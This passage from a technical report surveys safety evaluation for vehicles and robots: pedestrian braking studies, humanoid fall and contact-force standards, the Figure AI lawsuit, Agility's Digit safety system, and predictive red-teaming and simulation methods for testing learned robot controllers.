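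Amin and colleagues found that pedestrians hit by cars with the system were hurt about as badly as those hit by cars without it. They suggest that the system prevented about a fifth of the crashes and had no effect on the rest. In AAA's 2025 night tests, however, the car had slowed in five of the eight runs that ended in a collision with the dummy in ordinary clothes. The Swedish comparison had injury data for only 138 pedestrians hit by cars with the system, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

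Amin and colleagues contrast their result with earlier predictions that such systems would reduce the risk of death by 84–87%, and conclude that regulatory and consumer tests do not seem valid for real-life situations. That criticism is fair when a track score is used to predict how many crashes a car will avoid. It is too harsh on tests used to find failures, since AAA found the failure at night more than two years before the crash study did.

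Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that automatic braking alone was associated with 13% fewer property damage claims, and a bundle of safety features with up to 39% fewer. Most property damage doesn't involve pedestrians, so these figures are weak evidence about pedestrian crashes. US pedestrian deaths fell by nearly 11% in the first half of 2025, but the accompanying report did not directly attribute the fall to any cause.

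### Do better-rated cars hit fewer pedestrians?

The fleet studies compare cars with the system to cars without it, so they do not show whether cars rated superior hit fewer pedestrians than cars rated basic. Nobody appears to have published that comparison.

IIHS (2021) compared crash rates across its headlight ratings and found that cars with good-rated headlights had nearly 20% fewer night-time crashes per mile than cars with poor-rated ones. The reduction was 15% for acceptable headlights and 10% for marginal ones. Crash rates fell with each step up in rating, which is the pattern a researcher would hope to see for braking.

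Limited evidence suggests that braking systems differ in performance. Aylor reports that Subaru's system reduced pedestrian-related insurance claims by 35%, and Subaru's Forester was the most reliable car in the clothing trials. But insurance claims and police-reported crashes are different measures, and claims data from one manufacturer aren't enough to rank the systems.

A study of whether test-track ratings predict crash reductions looks feasible. If top-rated systems prevented 30% of pedestrian crashes and low-rated ones 15%, researchers would need roughly 840 crashes in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming equal exposure in the two groups. PARTS had 4,173 crashes involving cars with pedestrian braking. It keeps manufacturers anonymous, but it could group models by rating without naming them. Researchers would have to allow for differences in headlights, drivers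 and where the cars are used.

Comparing ratings will also become more important as cars without the system disappear. PARTS already has to adjust its estimates for cars from 2020 onwards because so few lack these features. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that manufacturers have met a pledge to put automatic braking on nearly all new US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). A federal rule requiring pedestrian detection in daylight and darkness takes effect in 2029, though the regulator wants to delay it until 2031. Performance still varies, and IIHS (2026) often rated cargo vans and work pickups marginal or poor in the same pedestrian test.

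### What service robots could copy

The institute introduced a test, compared crashes by condition and revised the test within about three years. A regulator could try the same with service robots, but it would be harder. Cicchino studied a single safety function, braking for pedestrians. A household robot may have to carry a kettle, open a door and help somebody out of a chair, and stopping is not always safe when the robot is supporting a person's weight.

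Cicchino also had a comparison group because manufacturers sold the same car with and without the system. Few robot makers would sell a version without a protective stop, but makers sometimes introduce a new sensor or software version gradually, and researchers could compare robots that have received it with those that have not yet.

An equivalent of the crash records would be harder to create for robots. Drivers generally have to report a crash that injures somebody, whereas a fall caused by a robot may go unrecorded or appear in a database that doesn't name the model. Compulsory reporting would not be enough if it only counted injuries. Cicchino could find the problem with unlit roads because police reports record the lighting, so a robot incident form would also need to record the conditions, including the light, the floor and what the robot was doing.

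## Humanoid robots: impact tests, falls and separate safety controls

A two-legged robot falls if somebody cuts its power while it is standing, because its motors have to keep correcting its balance. Safety engineers, however, have long assumed that a machine without power is harmless. When a worker presses the emergency stop on a conveyor belt or wheeled robot, a circuit disconnects the motors and the machine comes to rest.

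A falling humanoid leaves people little time to get out of the way. If a robot 1.75 m tall loses power while leaning 5° to one side and falls like a rigid rod, it takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor, and its head lands at about 7 m/s (26 km/h). A robot whose knees buckle would land less hard, but someone using a walking frame probably could not avoid either.

A Category 0 stop cuts a robot's power at once, while a Category 1 stop keeps the power on as the robot slows down and then cuts it. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* lists a Category 1 stop among the features that the US company Agility Robotics added to an earlier version of its humanoid, Digit. A humanoid can still fall after a Category 1 stop unless it reaches a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling, before the power is cut.

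A protective stop is harder to certify on a humanoid than on a wheeled robot. On a wheeled robot on level ground, the safety circuit only has to disconnect the motors, which it can do even if the robot's software has crashed. A humanoid needs working motors, a charged battery, tilt sensors and balance software to get into a safe posture such as kneeling. If one of these has caused the emergency, the robot may be unable to do so. Sárosi found that recent research on humanoids includes control methods that tolerate hardware failures and falls, but these methods still need part of the robot to keep working.

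### A draft standard for balancing robots

ISO is drafting a standard to address this problem, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, and any number of arms.

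The standard was proposed in 2025 because existing ones were not enough. According to a notice from the UK's Manufacturing Technologies Association, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings.

In June 2026 the document was a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning ISO had begun consulting the committee's members on it. A wider vote and final approval were still to come. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. Novanta, a technology company with a seat in the working group, says the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. That leaves room for new designs,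 but two robots could meet the same requirement through different tests.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO refers makers of robots for homes and other non-industrial settings to other standards, such as ISO 13482. The draft also excludes exoskeletons, robots that people ride, robots whose speed and direction an operator controls, and hazards from dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. A planned second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into a particular job.

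Sales of humanoid robots are outpacing work on the standard. Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) cites a projection that manufacturers will ship more than 50,000 humanoids in 2026.

### How hard a robot may hit somebody

In 2016, ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that sets numerical contact limits for robot arms that work beside people. Its pressure limits come from an experiment at the University of Mainz. Researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and increased the pressure until each volunteer first felt pain. The specification uses the 75th percentile of these thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers would feel some pain at the limit.

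The limits on total force come from a review of earlier research. Data on fractures come mainly from tests on cadavers, because researchers cannot break volunteers' bones. The specification's limits are intended to stay near the onset of pain, well below serious injury.

| Body region | Pressure limit when clamped | Force limit when clamped | Force limit for a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehead | 130 N/cm² | 130 N | None given |
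| Breastbone | 120 N/cm² | 140 N | 280 N |
| Abdomen | 140 N/cm² | 110 N | 220 N |
| Shin | 220 N/cm² | 130 N | 260 N |

Being clamped means being trapped between the robot and something solid. In a brief impact, the body part is free to recoil, and the specification allows twice the force and pressure, except on the head, which robots should avoid hitting at all. The shin limits match the 260 and 130 newtons that the European mower standard permits in a collision.

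The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) describes how ISO merged the specification into its main standard for industrial robots after nearly eight years of work. Part 1 of ISO 10218:2025 covers the robot's design, and Part 2 covers the complete application, including the tool and the surroundings. The contact limits belong in Part 2 because an arm that is harmless holding a sponge may be dangerous holding a screwdriver.

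To test a collision, a technician fixes a gauge in the robot's path. A spring inside the gauge imitates the stiffness of a body region, and a soft covering imitates skin and flesh. A sensor records the force, and a pressure-sensitive film shows whether a corner concentrated that force on a small spot. The technician runs the robot into the gauge at its working speed, then compares the force in the first half-second with the limits for a brief impact and any later force with the limits for clamping.

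The specification also includes a simple model for estimating a safe speed before the test. The peak force is *F* = *v*√(*μk*), where *v* is the collision speed and *k* is the stiffness of the body region. The effective mass *μ* is 1/(1/*m*₁ + 1/*m*₂), where *m*₁ is the person's moving mass and *m*₂ is the robot's.

For the chest, the specification gives a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 N/m. If a robot arm with a moving mass of 5 kg hits someone's chest, *μ* is 4.4 kg, and the arm reaches the 280-newton limit at 0.84 m/s. If a rigid 70 kg humanoid walks into the same person, *μ* is 25.5 kg, and the robot reaches the limit at 0.35 m/s. At 1 m/s, which is slower than most people walk, the force would be about 800 newtons, nearly three times the limit. Padding or flexible joints would reduce the force. Even a collision at exactly 280 newtons would exceed the pressure limit if the contact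 area were smaller than about 1.2 cm².

When a robot arm bolted to a bench passes such a test, there is a good chance that contact in use will resemble the test, because the arm repeats a known path beside a trained adult and assessors can list the places where it might touch somebody. A humanoid that chooses its own route and movements could hit a person anywhere, with its elbow, its knee or whatever it is carrying. A hand moving at the height of an adult's waist could hit a small child in the face, where the specification allows no free impact.

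The limits also cover only pain at the point of contact, not what happens afterwards. A steady push of about 53 newtons on the chest can tip over a 70 kg person whose heels are 10 cm behind their centre of gravity, unless they step back. The limit for clamping the chest is 140 newtons. A robot could stay within that limit, and so pass the gauge test, yet still push over an 85-year-old who is slow to step back. The test would not detect this because the gauge is fixed to a stand. The test also does not cover the robot falling on somebody.

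### The Figure AI lawsuit

The most prominent public dispute about impact tests on a humanoid concerns Figure AI, a California company that wants to put its robots in homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

Gruendel alleges that he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 robot in July 2025. According to the complaint, quoted in Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and generated forces "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain". By Gruendel's calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

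If both multiples are right, a skull would break at less than ten times the force that causes pain, so a robot that kept to a pain limit would have some margin before it fractured a skull. The multiples alone are not enough to calculate the force. Twenty times the specification's forehead limit is 2,600 newtons, while twenty times its limit for a brief impact to the chest is 5,600 newtons. An independent engineer would need to know which threshold Gruendel used, which part of the robot struck the gauge, and whether the robot could reach the test speed in normal operation. A maximum-speed test is relevant even if the robot usually moves slowly, because a malfunctioning controller might move it at full speed unless something else limits it.

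Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep in the steel door. According to the complaint, Figure had no formal system for reporting such incidents, largely abandoned work on an emergency stop, and removed a safety feature because of how it looked. Kalil, in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, reports a further allegation that a robot came within two feet (60 cm) of kicking a person in the head.

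Figure denies the claims. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would "thoroughly discredit" the allegations in court. Gruendel says Figure cited a change in business direction when it dismissed him on 2 September 2025, weeks after a raise and a positive review. Kalil also found a public post from 30 June in which Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach" and called its battery probably the safest on the humanoid market. The battery could be safe even if the robot's arms were dangerous, and Gruendel wrote the post before the alleged impact tests.

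No court had tested any of the claims at trial by 6 December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). A trial might not settle how dangerous the robot is. According to *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a summary by the law firm DDG, one of the three claims relies on a California law protecting employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation. Gruendel could therefore win on that claim without proving that the robot can break a skull, and Figure could defeat it by showing that it dismissed him for other reasons.

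The allegations already appear in an international monitor of AI incidents and hazards that researchers use to study AI harm. The entry, OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), relies on what the former employee alleges, so a researcher who counted every entry as an established event would be counting a disputed claim as fact.

Figure has since introduced a newer robot, Figure 03. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the company says its latest software completed 237 of 420 household trials in 30 homes where it had not trained. This is useful evidence of what the robot can do, but it does not answer Gruendel's question. The robot might have failed harmlessly in all 183 other trials, or nearly hit somebody in a successful one.

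### Safety controls outside the learned controller

Manufacturers can limit the harm from a learned controller even if they can't predict everything it will do. The learned controller chooses the movements, while a separate safety system checks a few measurable quantities, such as speed and distance, and overrides the controller if any of them goes outside its limits.

*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that earlier versions of Agility's humanoid Digit had to work behind physical barriers, but that Digit 5, which the company unveiled in September 2026, can work near people without barriers. The robot uses sensors to monitor for people and responds by moving away, stopping or sitting down. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026)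 describes a promotional video in which Digit drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

Kneeling, which Tangermann compares to cowering, reduces the distance the robot can fall. If the posture is stable without power, the safety system can then switch off the motors. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's technology chief, says the robot has several responses, depending on the kind of human presence it detects.

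The safety system has to respond while a person is still several metres away. Suppose that Digit walks at 1 m/s and, using invented times, takes 0.2 seconds to react, one second to stop and two more seconds to kneel. Before it stops, the robot covers 0.7 m and a person walking briskly towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.9 m, so it must detect the person at least 2.6 m away. To finish kneeling before the person arrives, it must detect them at least 5.8 m away. At a blind corner, its own cameras may not detect the person until they are much closer.

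For this reason, Agility is adding controls outside the robot. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, describes its partnership with FORT Robotics. FORT supplies a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot immediately, and technology that gives the robot information its own sensors can't collect. A camera above the corner could then warn the robot in time. *Beyond the Collision*, a supplier's article in Machine Design, proposes that a site-wide controller automatically slow robots when an area becomes crowded.

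How much such a system can guarantee depends on whether it can measure what causes the harm:

| Event | What the safety system could measure | What it could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| The robot walks towards a worker | Distance and speed | A stop before contact, if it detects the worker early enough |
| An arm swings too fast | Joint speed | A maximum speed |
| An arm traps somebody's hand | Force at the joints | A maximum force, if its sensors can detect the contact |
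| The robot loses its balance | Tilt | An attempt to kneel or fall more softly |
| The robot hands a hot pan to a child | Normal speed, distance and force | Nothing |

The pan is dangerous because it is hot and the robot is handing it to a child, who gets burned even if the robot moves slowly, stops at the right distance and lets go gently. An engineer could add a heat sensor to the gripper and a rule against handing hot objects to anyone. That would prevent this burn, but it wouldn't stop the robot from giving a child a kitchen knife, a bottle of bleach or a peanut the child is allergic to. Each new rule protects people only from a hazard that somebody has already listed, and the risk assessment behind ISO 13482 has the same weakness.

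Digit avoids most of this problem by keeping away from people. A warehouse robot can kneel whenever somebody approaches and still move boxes for the rest of the shift, but a care robot has to get close to people to hand them a cup of tea or help them out of a chair. Its safety system would have to allow contact and distinguish helpful touches from harmful ones.

### How far to trust the override

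Agility argues that barriers make large fleets commercially impractical. Daniel Diez, its chief business officer, told Bloomberg that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls. The company distinguishes "cooperative safety", which lets a robot work near people, from collaborative safety, which lets a person and a robot touch the same object at once. In Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, then a senior Agility executive, said there were "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids. A robot maker later said "we have solved it" when discussing the same problem in an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*.

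Customers cannot yet check that claim against experience, because Digit 5 does not ship until 2027. Claims Journal reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours and work at nine customer sites. Those hours may provide a lot of evidence about dropped boxes and worn joints. But earlier versions of Digit worked behind barriers, so they had very little exposure to the encounters that Digit 5 is meant to handle.

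The weakest part of the safety guarantee is the detection of people. According to heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the safety controller in an earlier Digit met performance level *d*, or at most one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure doesn't count cases where a working sensor misses a person. Digit 5's safety system is separate from the software that chooses the robot's movements, but it depends on AI algorithms to detect people.

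In the trials, two cars never slowed for a dummy with reflective strips, and many warehouse workers wear reflective clothing. Digit has different sensors and may not share this weakness, but a laboratory could test its detector by repeating the trials with people crouching, carrying large boxes or standing half-hidden behind a shelf. The laboratory should publish how often and from how far away the robot detected people in each condition.

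The chipmaker NVIDIA supplies the computer and safety software that Agility is building into Digit's human detection system. It also runs an inspection laboratory that Agility has joined. Controls, Drives & Automation's *physical AI Full stack safety* reports that a US accreditation body has confirmed the laboratory's competence and impartiality. But because NVIDIA both runs the laboratory and supplies the parts, outsiders have good reason to want the detection results as well as the certificate.

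Some critics doubt that legs are worth the risk. Bloomberg's report on Digit 5 describes legged humanoids as less predictable and more dangerous near people than similar robots on wheels. In a September 2025 essay, Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, advised people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Many warehouses have flat floors, where a wheeled base that stays upright without power would remove the worst of the fall hazard. Legs are easier to justify in buildings with stairs, but a fall on a staircase is also more dangerous.

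Daniele Pucci, who runs the Italian humanoid maker Generative Bionics, shares part of the critics' concern. He told Robotics & Automation News that a machine that is "clever on average" may not be safe in the worst case. His company combines independent safety controls with a sensor-covered skin that detects nearby objects, pressure and temperature. The skin could detect contact that a camera misses, and perhaps a hot pan against the robot's hand. The robot would still have to recognise that the person reaching for the pan is a child. The company plans its first tests in a working shipyard in early 2027.

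Diez argues that humanoid robots will reach homes by way of industry. Warehouses are a sensible place to find out whether the robots stop, kneel and stay upright reliably. But the people there are mostly trained adults, and an employer can forbid them to approach the robot. A million safe hours in warehouses would therefore be weak evidence about what happens when a toddler runs up to the robot and hugs its leg while it is carrying a pan.

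## Predicting a learned controller's failures from edited images

A robot arm at Google DeepMind succeeded in about 65% of its attempts to pick up objects from a table. When researchers changed the table's height by a few centimetres, the success rate fell to about 10%. When a person stood closer to the table than anyone had during training, the rate hardly changed.

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) that one could plausibly have predicted the reverse. The arm's learned controller had trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations with objects in many positions, so a small change in height looked harmless. A laboratory with time to test only one of the two conditions might well have chosen the person and missed the failure.

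Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. Majumdar and colleagues developed RoboART, a red-teaming method that predicts how well a controller will perform in off-nominal conditions without running the robot in them.

### From a camera image to a predicted success rate

RoboART starts with images that the robot's cameras took at the beginning of ordinary tasks. An image-editing model changes one factor in each image, following a written instruction, for example to turn the pink mat blue or add a person. It produces four versions, and a second model picks the best one or rejects them all. The researchers gave the second model only a shortened instruction, because the full text made it reject many acceptable edits.

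The controller then processes each edited image. Inside its neural network, the image becomes a long list of numbers called an embedding, which has 512 numbers in one of the controllers tested. RoboART measures how far apart two embeddings *a* and *b* are by their cosine distance:

*d* = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The distance is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. An edited image's anomaly score is its average distance from the few most similar images in a sample of the training data. A high score means the image is unfamiliar to this particular controller, even if a person would see nothing odd in it.

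RoboART flags an image as an anomaly if its score is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged roughly equals the controller's known failure rate in ordinary conditions. The predicted success rate under a changed factor *f* is then

*R*(*f*) ≈ 1 − *α*(*f*)

where *α*(*f*) is the share of the edited images that RoboART flags.

Suppose a controller succeeds 65% of the time and a tester has 100 ordinary images that were not in its training data. RoboART's rule sets the threshold at the 66th-lowest score, because (100 + 1) × 0.65 is 65.65, which rounds up to 66. If that score is 0.12, about 34 ordinary images score above it. The tester then edits all 100 images to show a blue tablecloth, and 70 of them score above 0.12, so the predicted success rate is 100% − 70%, or 30%. If the robot then succeeds in 8 of 20 physical trials with a real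 blue tablecloth, the true rate is about 40% and the prediction was about 10 percentage points too low.

The threshold rule comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that here limits how often RoboART flags new ordinary images. It gives no guarantee for edited images. It is a hypothesis that unfamiliar images lead to failures. The threshold makes only the totals match, so the 34 flagged images need not be the ones on which the robot fails.

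### Checking the predictions on a robot

Majumdar and colleagues tested the hypothesis in more than 500 physical trials with two controllers. The first, a diffusion controller, generates movements by starting from random ones and refining them step by step. The second, a hybrid, also uses diffusion, but far from an object it only picks a point to reach, and a conventional planner computes the route. Both succeeded about 65% of the time in ordinary conditions.

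The twelve off-nominal conditions were red, green or blue lighting, a red, green or blue table surface, either of two rubbish bins, a laptop, a candle, a person, and the changed table height. The researchers ran each controller at least 20 times in each condition and compared the results with predictions from 100 edited images. They also ran the anomaly detector on about 20 real images from each condition to check the detector without the editing step.

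| | Hybrid controller | Diffusion controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average error, real images | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Rank correlation, real images | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The rank correlation measures how well the predicted order of the conditions, from most to least harmful, matches the real one. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. With only twelve conditions, a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

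Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is true of a single condition, where chance could easily shift the measured rate by 0.2, but averaged over twelve conditions, perfect predictions would differ from the measured rates by only about 0.09. The hybrid controller's error of 0.10 is close to that level, while the diffusion controller's 0.19 is about twice as large. If the true rates were spread evenly from 10% to 65%, guessing 37.5% for every condition would give an average error of only 0.14, though it would not identify the worst condition.

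The results also depend on settings, such as how many similar images the detector compares. Across the settings the researchers tried, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid controller and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion controller. The headline figures come from settings near the top of those ranges. Someone testing a new controller could not know which settings work best without running the physical trials that the method is meant to avoid. For the real images, the researchers had to calibrate the diffusion controller's threshold to a success rate of 80% instead of 65%, because the original threshold flagged most images.

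The researchers made the edit for table height crudely, by zooming in on the part of the image that contained the table. Their published prompt for this edit also changes the colour of the mat, so unless the mat changed colour in the physical trials too, part of the predicted drop may be due to the colour.

Even so, the predictions seemed useful for improving the robot. The researchers collected about an hour of new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid controller was predicted to do worst (blue lighting, a blue table and the changed height). After further training, its success rate in those conditions was two to seven times as high. Its success rate also rose two- to fivefold under light and table colours for which they had collected no new data. But they did not report training a second copy of the controller on the same number of demonstrations from other conditions,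 so the gain does not show that choosing conditions by their predicted performance works better than choosing them at random.

### Later tests of the idea

*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025), which also has Majumdar as an author, gives a fairer comparison. The researchers used a similar embedding measure on unedited images to decide which kind of extra demonstrations to collect. In three simulated tasks with 20 extra demonstrations, controllers succeeded on average in 63% of attempts when the researchers chose the data using the measure, 61% when they used test runs, and 53% when they divided the data evenly between factors. With 100 extra demonstrations, the averages were closer, at 67%, 69% and 64%.

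Zha and colleagues also applied the measure to π0, a vision-language-action model, on a real arm. In two tasks, folding a towel and putting a computer mouse in a drawer, using the measure led to the same choice of factors to work on as using physical trials. This agreement is encouraging for ranking conditions, but it does not test the image editing or the predicted success rates.

No outside group appears to have repeated the RoboART experiment. The closest independent evidence is less favourable to predictions made without a robot. Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, trained 281 controllers to grasp a network cable and plug it in with a five-fingered hand, and ran about 1,700 physical trials. They calculated 67 measures from recorded data to see whether any correlated with success. Only five did, and only for plugging in the cable within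 one family of controllers. All five described how smooth and direct the predicted movements were.

None of the 67 measures tracked success at grasping, the task in the RoboART trials. Abbas and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which recorded images do not reproduce. They did not test RoboART's score, and they compared different controllers in nearly the same conditions, while RoboART compares conditions for a single controller. But RoboART also relies on images from before first contact.

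The surprising result about table height does not hold for every robot. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,331 physical trials of π0, in which table height mattered less than the camera's viewpoint or the object's position. The controller had trained with the table 1 inch and 3 inches above a reference height, and the new height was between them, at 2 inches. A laboratory therefore cannot apply one controller's list of dangerous conditions to another. The list may not even hold for the same controller after an update, since Gao and colleagues warn that an updated controller can encounter situations outside the data used to calibrate a predictor.

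### Using the predictions in certification

A certification laboratory could use RoboART to decide which conditions to test physically. If it had a hundred candidate conditions and time for ten, it could test the robot in the eight with the worst predicted performance and in two chosen at random from the rest, in case RoboART had wrongly cleared some of them. The predictions would only need to rank the conditions roughly correctly. A method from Liao and colleagues could also reduce the number of physical trials. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next trial that would be most informative. It typically needed 60 to 80 trials to match the accuracy of 100 random ones.

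The laboratory would need the manufacturer's cooperation, because RoboART requires the controller's embeddings and images from ordinary operation, such as the training data. The manufacturer could run RoboART itself and submit the results, but the laboratory would then have to trust the manufacturer's choice of settings.

RoboART is far too coarse to certify that injuries are rare. If the acceptable rate is one injury in 10,000 tasks, an error of 0.19 is 1,900 times that rate. More images would not solve the problem, because the threshold depends on a failure rate that someone must measure first. For a robot that fails once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, the threshold rule needs at least 9,999 ordinary images. By the rule of three, confirming that it fails no more often than that would take about 30,000 physical trials without a failure. The experiment's 65% rate came from 30 trials per controller,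 so it could be off by about 17 percentage points either way.

The method also covers only the start of a task. If a child runs into a kitchen while a robot is carrying a pan across it, the child is not in the first image. Majumdar and colleagues suggest editing images from several moments in a task, which would help if one of the edits added a child. They also acknowledge that RoboART cannot detect a change that the cameras don't show, such as a kettle being full instead of empty.

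Finally, RoboART predicts task success but not harm, a limitation it shares with Figure's household trials. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) looks for unsafe behaviour more directly by running the controller inside generated video that starts from an edited image.

### Changing the shape of the object

Two objects can look almost the same to a camera and still behave differently in a gripper. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) search for small shape changes that make a controller fail. Their method starts with a 3D model of an object that the robot handles well, such as a USB plug. A vision-language model or a person chooses points on its surface to move, while other points stay fixed. The program generates many altered versions, runs the controller on each in a physics simulator,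 keeps the shapes that caused the most failures, and alters those again.

In a simulated test with 22 household objects, the search found shapes that cut a grasping controller's success rate by an average of 76% relative to its original level. When the researchers limited how far the points could move, the reduction was still 58%. Random changes to the same points cut success by 65%, so finding bad shapes did not require a very sophisticated search.

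Goel and colleagues then 3D-printed two altered plugs and ran 40 physical trials with each. They also retrained the controller on each altered shape in simulation and tried it on the real arm:

| Plug | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real arm after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 90% | 85% and 95% |
| First altered shape | 25% | 22.5% | 90% |
| Second altered shape | 45% | 55% | 82.5% |

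The simulator predicted the real success rates to within 10 percentage points, but for only three shapes in one task. Goel and colleagues caution that simulated results may match real ones less closely for other tasks and objects, because a simulator only approximates friction and contact. Their method also does not explain why a shape causes failures.

Unlike RoboART, the search needs no access to the controller's internals, so an outside laboratory could run it if the manufacturer supplied a working copy of the controller. It shows one way the controller can fail but not how often that would happen, because nobody knows how many homes contain a plug of that shape.

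The search takes hours for each object. Goel (2026), in *Red and Blue Teaming for Robust Manipulation Under Geometric Robustness*, trained a model called CrashGen on the results of earlier searches to propose damaging shapes in seconds. In simulation, CrashGen found at least one such shape for more than 80% of objects it had not trained on. Retraining a grasping controller on these shapes raised its success with unfamiliar objects by up to 30% on a real robot, compared with retraining on the original shapes alone. Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboMD*, search more broadly by training a model to map where failures are likely. They report finding up to 23% more distinct weaknesses than methods that rely on vision-language models.

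Generating test objects quickly matters for certification because a manufacturer can train its robot on any fixed set, as it could with a standard hedgehog dummy. A laboratory that can generate new shapes in seconds could print a different set for every robot and keep it secret until the test is over.

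## Testing learned controllers in simulated worlds

RoboART predicts failures from an edited image of the moment before the robot starts to move. In a simulated world, the controller can attempt the whole task, so a tester can check, without risking damage or injury, whether it reaches for the wrong cup or drops the right one.

### Physics simulators and world models

A physics simulator calculates what happens from explicit models of the robot and the objects around it. Engineers give each object a shape, mass and friction coefficient, and put it in a virtual room with a copy of the robot. The simulator draws the images the robot's cameras would produce there, and the controller responds with a movement, as it would in a real room. The simulator then works out the forces and contacts, moves everything accordingly and draws the next images. This repeats until the robot finishes the task or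 runs out of time.

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) set up 120 tabletop tasks in this way, using a catalogue of about 300 objects, and ran five controllers ten times on each task. The controllers had learned from recordings of real robots how to move a robot arm, so they had no chance to adapt to the simulator's quirks. The best one succeeded in 28% of its runs.

The simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can automatically check the result and record when the robot grasps the wrong object, drops something or bumps into things. In one run that counted as a success, the robot also put an orange it hadn't been asked to move in the bin. RoboLab's tasks mostly involve rigid objects, since cloth, cables and bags are much harder to simulate.

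A world model is a learned simulator that generates what a robot's cameras would record after each movement. It learns from video how a towel folds or a cup falls, so nobody has to specify the towel's stiffness. But the generated video can violate the laws of physics. In one clip from a Google DeepMind world model, an object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling a different one.

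A person or a model also has to judge from the video whether the robot succeeded. In *WorldGym*, Sherry Yang uses a vision-language model for this and reports that the resulting success rates correlate highly with real ones. Such models can be unreliable outside their training data. Gao and colleagues cite one whose accuracy, averaged over successes and failures, was 99% on its training videos but 62% on new ones filmed from a person's viewpoint, where guessing would score 50%. Neither people nor models can tell from a video exactly how hard a gripper squeezed.

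### Measuring agreement with real robots

Researchers usually check a simulator by running several controllers both in simulation and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates. The Pearson correlation measures how close the results are to a straight line:

*r* = Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *xᵢ* is the real success rate of controller *i*, *yᵢ* is its simulated success rate, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

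The mean maximum rank violation measures how badly the simulation misorders the controllers:

MMRV = (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| × *w*(*i*, *j*)

The term *w*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the simulation puts controllers *i* and *j* in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each controller therefore contributes the largest real difference among its wrongly ordered pairs, and a perfect ranking scores 0.

An invented example with three controllers shows how the two measures work:

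| Controller | Real success | Simulated success | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 0.10 |
| C | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |

The simulation wrongly ranks C above B, whose real success rate is 10 percentage points higher. The rank violation is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.07, and the correlation is 0.79. If A's simulated success were 25% instead of 50%, the simulation would also rank C above A, a much worse mistake, and the rank violation would rise to 0.23.

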